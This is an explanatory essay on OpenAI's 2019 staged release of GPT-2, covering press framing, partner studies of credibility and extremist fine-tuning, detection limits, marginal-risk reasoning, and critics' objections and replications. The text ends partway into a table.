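# OpenAI's 2019 withholding of GPT-2 and the credibility costs of AI precaution

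## What OpenAI withheld in February 2019, and why

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI, then a non-profit artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a computer model that writes text. It declined to publish the full version at that time because it feared that people would use it to do harm. It released the model in steps, starting with the smallest version. When it released the largest, nearly nine months after the announcement, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, many researchers had ridiculed the decision. People who doubt later warnings about AI still bring it up, usually by saying that OpenAI called a text generator too dangerous to release and nothing happened. The first half of that claim is inaccurate, and the error dates from the first two days of press coverage.

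### How GPT-2 worked and what it could do

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a piece of text. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the idea as a product of probabilities:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here x is the whole text, s₁ to sₙ are its words (or fragments of words) in order, and each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. A model that estimates these probabilities well can also generate text. A user types an opening, and the program picks one of the likely next words, adds it to the text, and repeats.

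The estimates come from a neural network, a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's guesses with the actual next words in an enormous amount of text and adjusts the parameters to improve the guesses. Their final values are the model's weights. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, points out that the best description of a trained model is the model itself, meaning its code and weights. Anyone who downloads these can run the system, alter it, pass it on, or fine-tune it by training it a little further on texts they choose. Withholding a model therefore means, in practice, withholding its weights.

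GPT-2 scaled up an existing method. It had more than ten times the parameters of GPT, which OpenAI had published in 2018, and more than ten times the training data. Radford and colleagues gathered web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, about 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. They trained four versions of the model. OpenAI first gave their sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters and later corrected the first three to 124, 355 and 774 million. The February headlines were about the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters.

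GPT-2's most famous output is a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI staff supplied two sentences announcing the discovery, and the model continued with a named biologist, a plausible university in La Paz and a description of the valley. Cockburn (2019) mentions in an Independent report, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, that this sample reportedly took ten attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that a good sample usually took a few tries and, in a footnote, that staff had picked the published samples by hand. According to the announcement, the model gave reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Its text sometimes repeated itself, changed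 subject for no reason or described fires burning under water.

The test results were just as uneven. Without any training on the tests, the largest version set new records on seven of eight standard language-modeling tests. In one, which involves predicting the last word of a passage and requires following the whole passage, the model got 63% right. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%. The model did badly on other tasks, answering only 4.1% of factual questions correctly. Its summaries of news articles scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and its English-to-French translations scored slightly below word-by-word substitution from a dictionary. Radford and colleagues judged its performance on tasks it had not trained for "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

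In February 2019, OpenAI had a model that could write fluently for about a page but was unreliable about facts. That unreliability would rule it out for most uses, but it hardly matters to somebody who wants to fabricate a news story. This is why a model so weak at answering questions could still worry the people who had built it.

### What the announcement kept back

OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training dataset and the training code. It released the smallest version, the code needed to generate text from it, and the technical paper. The paper gave the sizes of all four networks and explained how the team had built the dataset, so a competent group with money for computing could repeat the process. Shevlane notes that OpenAI added a line to the small model's standard open-source licence asking users to act responsibly and to label text as GPT-2's work. He knows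 of no attempt to enforce it.

The announcement named four kinds of misuse, that is, deliberate harmful use by people:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

People were already doing all four by hand, but OpenAI argued that models like GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper to produce. The post came closest to demonstrating this with a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which wrote reviews for a chosen star rating and product category. OpenAI also listed uses it welcomed, including writing assistants, better dialogue systems and translation.

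OpenAI withheld the weights that day and, as a separate act, issued a public warning explaining why. Had it published the paper and quietly kept the large model, few people outside the field would have noticed. OpenAI explained its decision because it wanted a debate about publishing, and it said so in its post. It called the decision an experiment four times. It wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what to publish and what to withhold, a question people in biotechnology and computer security had long debated. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

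OpenAI claimed that withholding the model would mean fewer organisations could reproduce it and publish the result at first, which would give the field more time for discussion. It did not claim that it could keep the technology out of circulation, and it acknowledged that some researchers were able to reproduce and publish the model themselves. The decision should be judged against that limited aim, since OpenAI never promised to prevent fake text.

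The February post contained no schedule for releasing the rest. The term "staged release", meaning publishing a family of models from smallest to largest with time in between to look for harm, first appeared in an update in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes the whole sequence as a staged release from February onward. Shevlane reads it as looking at first like a partial release, with a hint that OpenAI might return to the question. Readers in February had no assurance that the full model would ever appear, which helps explain their reactions.

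### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI did not use those words or call the model dangerous in the announcement. Its closest statement was that, because of concerns about malicious applications, "we are not releasing the trained model".

The Next Web, a technology news site, reconstructed how the stronger claim, that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", spread. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, under an agreement not to publish before a set time. When this embargo lifted on 14 February, many stories appeared at once, and most led with the withholding. On 15 February, Cockburn's headline in the Independent attributed the phrase to the model's creators, although the article accurately quoted OpenAI's milder wording. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019), published the same day, put the phrase in quotation marks.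 Wired used "Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described at the time as Wired's interpretation of what OpenAI had said. A week later, Slate published an article by Mak that posed the idea as a question, *When Is Technology Too Dangerous to Release to the Public?* *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter published that month in the machine-learning magazine The Gradient, also traced the phrase to media coverage.

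MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-2 produced fake news, bogus tweets and "plenty of gibberish", which is a fair description of the model.

The paraphrase was reasonable for a short headline, since OpenAI had said it was withholding a model for fear of what people would do with it. But it changed the claim in two ways. It presented a doubt as a finding, when OpenAI's position, as The Next Web reported it, was that it did not know the model to be dangerous and was not sure that it was safe. The paraphrase also tied to GPT-2 a concern that OpenAI's representatives said was more about text generators in general. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI for sending journalists one email about two subjects, a particular model and the ethics of releasing models at all. That criticism seems right, because OpenAI could guess what the headlines would be when it briefed reporters under embargo on a model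 it would not publish.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" persisted anyway. The Next Web, which had complained about such headlines in February, ran *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) on the day of the final release. In April 2026, the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) reshared Slate's old article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*, which omits the earlier "may be" and attributes the claim to OpenAI.

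### Why the fear seemed reasonable

Much of the background was political. Two days after the announcement, Kahn's Bloomberg article *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019) recalled the FBI's conclusion that Russia had spread false news reports on social media to sway American voters in 2016. People had to write those stories, but GPT-2 looked able to produce similar ones without a human writer. Early testing did not change that impression. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the team had quickly found it easy to produce malicious-looking text, a remark repeated in TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019).

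In an interview with The Verge, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), OpenAI's policy director compared GPT-2 to deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. Programmers had released the face-swapping code openly, and people around the world soon used it to make pornography of women and men who had not consented. The same article quotes Miles Brundage, also of OpenAI, calling a release of the full models "irreversible". However likely the harm was, OpenAI could publish withheld weights later but could not recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

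Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, had co-written a report on the misuse of AI a year earlier. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which had 26 authors, set out how criminals, states and others might use AI to cause harm. Shevlane summarises the report as treating AI as a technology with both good and harmful uses, and warning that others often reproduce new algorithms within days or weeks. It asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing, or not publish at all, and left the question open. Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a Charter, a statement of its principles, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was arguing this in public. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats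 in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, called the decision unusual in a community that is "usually extremely open" about sharing trained models.

A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him in an interview that colleagues and acquaintances tried early versions of the model during 2018 and didn't know what to make of "deep fakes for text". Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, in an airport, he generated false stories about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was startled by how good they had become. He posted samples to colleagues, noting which had come out on the first try, and they grew more alarmed.

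Cameron also gave two reasons that had little to do with GPT-2's capabilities. The first was symbolic. He argued that progress would speed up, and that laboratories would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publishing habits while the issue still looked like a joke. The second was competition. In late January 2019, Google researchers had published a blog post on a related system, which listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. OpenAI's staff concluded that others were about to raise the subject, and they wanted to frame it first.

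These recollections were gathered between 2019 and 2021 from someone with a stake in how the story is told. There is still good reason to believe them, because they are not especially flattering and a second member of the policy team confirmed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision. They complicate the usual account, in which OpenAI was frightened by its own model. OpenAI was partly guarding against misuse of GPT-2 and partly practicing for models it expected to be more dangerous. The announcement mentions the second purpose in its passages on publication norms, but the headlines covered only the first.

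### The four releases

In May OpenAI began sharing the two larger versions privately with selected research partners, while continuing the public releases in order of size. By August it expected to publish the largest version within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to stop. The dates below follow the timeline that Solaiman and colleagues published.

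| Date in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Size as first reported | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a first tool for detecting GPT-2's text |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the release, a model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
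| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detection model |

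## How the staged release worked and what it found

The staged release that OpenAI set out in May 2019 put pauses between successively larger versions of GPT-2 so that people could examine each one, discuss its likely effects and see how it was used in public. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful for misuse. It hoped that experience with one version would help it decide about the next.

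### From one version to the next

OpenAI published one version of GPT-2 at a time and watched for misuse. Meanwhile, a few outside research groups tested the larger versions in private, and OpenAI's staff worked on detecting GPT-2's text and talked to security experts, policymakers and companies that disinformation campaigns might target. OpenAI then used the results to decide whether to publish the next size, and explained its decision in a blog post. Eleven weeks passed between the third release and the last.

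In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before publishing the 355-million-parameter version:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size
- what part a person still had to play in producing the text
- how likely others were to build and publish an equivalent model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, plus experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not observe
- demonstrations of possible misuse, such as the Amazon review generator
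- how strongly people wanted the model for good purposes
- advice from experts and other interested parties

OpenAI did not say how it weighed the items on the list, or how much misuse or how convincing a text would halt the next release, and it admitted it was still unsure about some of the items. It justified the May release by arguing that the 355-million-parameter version, though riskier than the smallest one, was much less risky than the largest, and that many groups could already train something about as capable.

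By August OpenAI had four partners. Cornell University was studying whether people fall for machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies' Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was developing tests for social bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was examining whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

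Some of these arrangements took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the standard agreement, hoping other developers would reuse it. A partner could use the model only for approved research, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. The partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. OpenAI could also offer a secure interface that returned text, so a partner did not need a copy of the model.

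These terms gave OpenAI some control over the people examining its product, and the two sides had other ties. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the journal article on the Cornell research, disclosed that OpenAI had provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage worked there. Still, a company that only wanted an excuse to release the model would not have chosen the kind of partner findings that OpenAI published in 2019.

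### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps, of Cornell's government department, and Miles McCain imagined a disinformation campaign in which a person invents the opening of a news story and GPT-2 writes the rest. They described their first experiment in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a New York Times report about the seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing. They then surveyed 500 people, who all read the genuine opening followed by either one of the three GPT-2 texts or the rest of the real article.

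Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible. For the GPT-2 texts, the figure ranged from 58% to 72%. About a quarter of the real article's readers would have shared it on social media, and the figure for the least credible GPT-2 text did not differ significantly.

OpenAI cited the 72% and the 83% in August, with a footnote explaining that a person had selected the samples. The 72% was for the best of three texts, which had been chosen as the best of 20, and every reader first saw two paragraphs of real Times reporting. This is a fair test for the campaign Kreps and McCain had in mind, since a propagandist would also throw away bad drafts, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-2 could do unsupervised. Kreps and McCain also used a version that was already public, so the 72% measured what anyone could do with a free download.

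Further studies compared the three larger versions. In one, the researchers again picked the most readable three or four of 20 texts from each version. In October they stopped choosing texts by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version from the first sentence of the same Times article, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 readers per version through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

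| Version (parameters) | Hand-picked texts: readers who found them credible | Unselected texts: mean credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

In both studies, going from 355 million to 774 million parameters made a clear difference, but going on to 1.5 billion made very little. The gain of 0.19 points was not statistically significant, although Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more readers. Of the largest version's 200 readers, 19 gave their story full marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version.

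A score of 6.91 averages roughly 3 out of 4 per question, so the typical reader found the stories fairly credible, though many could not follow their logic. One reader complained that a story from the 355-million-parameter version described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none of them said a machine might have written it.

People can find a story credible without changing their minds because of it. In the journal article, published a year after the final release, Kreps and colleagues reported that reading GPT-2's texts did little to change people's views on foreign policy.

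### Extremist text and the limits of detection

The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their own purposes. They collected writings and speeches from four ideologies (white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism), fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each collection, and generated about 50 samples from every copy. The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their samples mostly held to one ideological line. When software grouped the samples by topic, the four ideologies formed distinct clusters. In one lapse, the white-supremacist copy produced a passage attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had set out opposing arguments to rebut them.

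The researchers thought extremists would be less interested in faking news than in flooding online discussions, where GPT-2's factual errors would hardly matter because a comment only has to be roughly relevant to what came before. But the experiment showed only that the adaptation was possible. Middlebury had not yet run its planned survey of whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the samples from real extremist writing, and the study did not measure whether the samples would persuade anyone.

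Software might be able to spot GPT-2's text even if people could not. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, used simple statistics about words and word pairs. It was right 88% of the time about the smallest version's text and 74% about the largest version's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely words at each step, which makes the text more predictable. By November, OpenAI had a stronger detector, built on a language model, that identified about 95% of the largest version's text.

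That was still far from enough. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If, for example, 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of them. But it would also flag 49,500 posts written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990.

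An adversary could make detection harder still. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's detection methods fell from between 83% and 85% to 76% after the model was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Middlebury saw a steeper drop when it tried a detector from Grover, a similar system for generating and detecting fake news, on its extremist samples. The detector missed most of them, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged posts from one network of accounts could give an investigator reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

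Detection also became an argument for publishing. Detectors trained on a larger model's text worked better, and Grover's developers had argued that releasing large models helps defenders. In August Solaiman and colleagues accepted part of this but objected that a release also enables misuse and defences can fail. In November OpenAI said it was publishing the full model partly to make detection easier. It also published the detector, but acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade it.

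### Watching for misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They divided possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was amateurs, and the next was people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The highest was advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims that often work for states.

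The monitoring turned up discussion of misuse, but few explicit plans, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale abuse. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest to February's press coverage, and that interest had declined by mid-May. If OpenAI was right, its public warning had produced some of the discussion that the monitoring picked up. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It had also seen many welcome uses, including a code-completion tool, research on grammar correction, and poetry.

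OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked the resources to track the most capable groups and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. It kept its exact methods secret because the people it was watching would move elsewhere if they knew where it looked. This was a good reason, but the secrecy meant that outsiders could not judge how thorough the search had been.

The difficulty of monitoring the most capable groups mattered less to the release decision than one might expect, because a state agency could probably train its own GPT-2. Withholding the weights mainly held back people with less skill and money, who are also the most likely to discuss their plans on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to work mostly on groups with low or moderate capability.

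A more serious problem was that an eleven-week pause could easily end before any misuse occurred. Programmers had already built tools for running GPT-2 on the discussion sites Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues saw potential for abuse in these tools, but thought that turning them into a working malicious operation would be slow. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent, so seeing little misuse of the smaller versions over the summer was limited evidence about the largest.

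The smallest GPT-2, public since February, was not necessarily safe either. Solaiman and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned it to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing.

### More cautious in August, readier in November

In August, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell results, together with evidence that Grover could write more plausible propaganda than people do, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The same post announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version. In November, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell results made it "more inclined to release" the largest version, because that version's credibility score of 6.91 was only slightly above the 774-million-parameter version's 6.72.

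These statements are compatible, but they rest on different comparisons, and readers had not become harder to fool between August and November. In August OpenAI compared GPT-2's text with that of the New York Times, and in November it compared the largest version with the one it had published eleven weeks earlier.

The August release does poorly on the November test. The report published with it already showed that the share of readers who believed hand-picked texts rose from about 66% with the 355-million-parameter version to about 75% with the 774-million-parameter version. October's scores showed the same jump. OpenAI therefore went ahead with the release that brought the larger measured gain in credibility, and that release then became the baseline against which the final one looked small.

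Suppose a developer's rule is to publish any model that is riskier than its last published model by no more than a small amount, d. After n releases the total risk can grow by n × d, so with enough releases the rule permits any model, however risky. GPT-2 came in only four sizes, which kept the problem small in 2019, but a developer who follows the rule can always make the steps smaller.

Specialists now call this marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what existing alternatives already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, describes a "boiling frog" scenario in which a series of releases, each adding a little risk, ends with the release of something unacceptably dangerous.

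OpenAI's reasoning is still defensible. Nobody could recall the 774-million-parameter version once it was out, so withholding the largest version could prevent only the harm it would add to what the earlier releases had already made possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues more generally for judging open models by their marginal risk. It also points out that an open release can be compared with a more restricted one, such as access through a company's interface, instead of with the status quo.

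I think that the choice of baseline is where OpenAI's November argument was too narrow.

Comparing the last two versions of GPT-2 was the right way to decide whether to release the last one, but deciding whether to release the whole series required a baseline that didn't depend on OpenAI's earlier releases, such as the text tools available before February 2019 or a GPT-2 that outsiders could use only through an interface.

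Comparing GPT-2 with other available models might also have supported release, because other groups had published larger language models since August. OpenAI mentioned those models but said it was keeping to its original plan so that the field would have an example of a complete staged release, a reason that would have applied whatever the staged release found.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), comparing a model with a baseline on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because people later fine-tune the weights. The Cornell scores applied to GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it, but Middlebury had shown that others could readily change it.

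One remedy is to set a limit in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds with a margin of safety for uncertainty, and to measure increases in risk against an appropriate base case. OpenAI had no such threshold. It had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan. Middlebury then reported that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI kept to its plan. In its November post, OpenAI also reported that readers found the text convincing and that detection was unreliable. It weighed these findings against the small gain over the previous version and the lack of strong evidence of misuse, but did not explain how. Publishing may well have been the right decision, but it is hard to name a finding, short of an actual incident, that would have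 prevented it.

### What other developers took up

Solaiman and colleagues closed with three recommendations. One was that developers work out principled ways to weigh harms against benefits before publication, which OpenAI had found difficult. Another was to make it easier for outsiders to test unpublished models. Negotiating with each partner separately had been laborious, so they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, much as geneticists share genomic data. Each additional partner would make a leak more likely, but a short list would shut out researchers who could not afford to train such models.

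Their last recommendation was that laboratories should talk to each other before publishing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether or how soon others would publish something similar, and it was largely unable to find out how far replication attempts had got. Yet it had to weigh the likelihood of replication, among other factors, at every step.

Some of this work moved to the Partnership on AI, a group of AI companies, researchers and civil-society organisations that includes OpenAI. OpenAI and the Partnership held a discussion of publication norms in March 2019 and began a joint project in June. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release a useful experiment.

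A few other developers also limited their releases that year. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington at first withheld the larger versions of their Grover model and gave other researchers early access. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language software, kept some of its own models private and published an explanation of what chatbots cannot do. AI21 Labs, a start-up, used OpenAI's latest release as a guide to what was safe to publish. It released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

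Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had achieved little for a model that others could easily rebuild, but that it might be useful as a precedent. OpenAI again restricted access with GPT-3, the successor it announced in 2020, but this time it offered the model through an interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation without holding the weights. This addressed two weaknesses of the 2019 procedure, because a company that runs the model itself can see how people use it and can withdraw access later. However, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* cautions against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can get around an interface's safeguards.

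The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, written in 2026 while the developer Anthropic was restricting access to a new model, concludes that gradual release never caught on and that the industry chose safeguards over withholding. Before launching a model, developers hired people to attack it, tested it for dangerous abilities, published the results and trained it to refuse harmful requests. Meta went further and published the weights of its LLaMA models.

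This account is right about who could use the models but less accurate about the weights. Anyone can download all four versions of GPT-2, whereas OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. In that sense, the companies selling access withheld more than OpenAI had in 2019. They had less need to present this as a precaution, because selling access gave them a commercial reason to withhold the weights.

When developers did publish weights, new models were again compared with earlier releases. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, including on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and about level with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so by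 that comparison the release added little. The best models on the same test, some of them open, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

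## The 2019 objections, from ridicule to replication

Most of the criticism of OpenAI's decision came in the two weeks after the announcement, well before OpenAI mentioned a staged release, and much of it was mockery. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, pointed out in a tweet he marked as a joke that every new human can potentially generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web reprinted the tweet.

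LeCun's joke contains an argument that nobody should restrict a program for writing lies, since people can already write them and nobody restricts people for that. The usual reply was about cost. Ryan Lowe, a McGill University doctoral student who disclosed that he had interned at OpenAI in 2017, made it at some length in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. He conceded that governments already recruit thousands of people to write slanted comments, but argued that a program that wrote as well as a person would let groups without that kind of money do the same, and would let governments do far more of it. That answers LeCun's argument about text generators in general, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was good enough to worry about, a question Lowe deliberately set aside.

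Other critics argued seriously and often made several objections at once, some of which weaken others. For instance, if GPT-2 was nothing special, science can't have lost much by going without it for a while.

### A bigger version of a familiar model

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the best-known attack, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, a blog post that Zeus News copied. He argued that OpenAI had applied standard tools to a new dataset, that tens of equally strong laboratories could have made a similar advance within a month or two, and that OpenAI therefore had no grounds for treating its model as a special case. He listed the recent work that GPT-2 followed, including Google's language model BERT and a Google program that had used the same type of network to compose piano music. Lipton still thought the danger was real, as he had since 2015, when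 he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

A shorter version circulated as a tweet, which Shevlane quotes: GPT-2 had beaten the previous record on one test by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now". The test measures perplexity, which comes from the probability p(x) that a model assigns to a real text of n words:

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

On a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48, and the previous best was 18.3. Lower is better, and a model with a perplexity of 18 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely next words. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, answered with a different test in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. When models predicted the last word of a long passage, the previous best perplexity was 99 and GPT-2's was 8.6, while people score between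 1 and 2.

Both sides were selective about the numbers they cited. On Zelikman's own test, the share of right answers had risen by only four percentage points. Perplexity is arguably the better guide here, though, because a text generator uses all of its probabilities, not just its top guess.

People who had worked on such systems were also struck by GPT-2's text. Lowe remembered searching his own dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He would have been moderately impressed by a model that merely kept the biologist's name consistent in the unicorn story. He also addressed the suspicion that GPT-2 was reciting memorised text, noting that its samples shared fewer word sequences with the training data than a comparable set of human writing did. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous" headline was overwrought,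 but she compared the step from an earlier, cruder program to GPT-2 with the step from a dripping faucet to Niagara Falls.

Hugh Zhang, who wrote the open letter in The Gradient asking OpenAI to publish, was less impressed. He noticed that the unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and he argued that a fanciful opening hides nonsense because nonsense fits it. He thought none of the published samples was ready for malicious use. He also judged the unselected samples to be much worse than the selected ones, but he had linked to the wrong page. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the right samples were much closer to the selected ones.

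Nearly everyone agreed that the method was not new, including Lowe and Howard, the co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the techniques. But Howard argued that academics reward new methods while everybody else cares about what a thing can do, and that the hard step in technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. His argument seems the right reply to the objection that GPT-2 was "nothing special", because someone who wants fake text doesn't care whether the model's design is original.

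Shevlane draws out a further difficulty with the objection. AI research moves in small steps spread over many papers, so a critic can describe almost any model as the ordinary next one. If that were enough to justify publication, no laboratory could ever have a reason to withhold anything. Lipton's remark about tens of laboratories, by contrast, is a prediction, and events over the rest of 2019 tested it.

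### Who rebuilt GPT-2

Within days, critics argued that withholding GPT-2 would prevent no harm if others could rebuild it, since anyone bent on misuse could copy a rebuilt version or make their own. Some estimated how long rebuilding it would take. An assistant professor at New York University, whom Shevlane quotes from press coverage, was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

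Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. A rented server with eight graphics processors cost $7.34 an hour, so running ten for a month would cost a little over $50,000, and trial and error might double that. A group in less of a hurry could buy its own equipment and spend around $20,000, but would wait ten months. He guessed that at least a couple of months would pass before anyone succeeded. Zelikman, though he supported OpenAI, also expected a public copy within a few months.

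The first comparable system was Grover, a fake-news model that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built in less than two months. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, followed with a replication of GPT-2 itself. He had almost no experience with the software and had never used this type of network. He spent roughly 200 hours on the project and used free computing time from Google that he valued at about $43,000. In June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind.

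OpenAI tried to dissuade Leahy from publishing. By the following day he was on a call with Jack Clark and some of the scientists behind GPT-2, and Clark described how Russia had used disinformation on social media during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to Buck, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of hypothetical superintelligent systems. Buck expected little direct harm from GPT-2, but he argued that laboratories would one day build far more dangerous systems and that it would help if they were already used to taking their time. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become known as the first person to break that norm.

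Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's, probably because he had trained it on too little text. His *Addendum* (2019) says that this did not affect his main reasons for withholding it, and that publishing even a poor copy would undermine his message. OpenAI's policy survived its first serious challenge only because one student was open to persuasion, and the argument that persuaded him was not about the danger of GPT-2.

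Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published the full weights of OpenGPT-2 on 22 August 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, like the original. On the usual tests, its perplexity was generally slightly worse than that of the largest GPT-2 and better than that of the 774-million-parameter version. *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that neither student had a background in language modeling.

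The cost of OpenGPT-2 is harder to establish. The students used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Their blog post originally included that figure, but they removed it as misleading after a commenter remarked that "you can too" applied only to people with a spare half million. They had trained ten models and the first was the best, so most of the computing had gone to experiments that did not help. Gokaslan thought a single careful attempt would cost under $10,000 and take more than a month.

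| Date in 2019 | Who built it | Parameters of the largest model | What they published |
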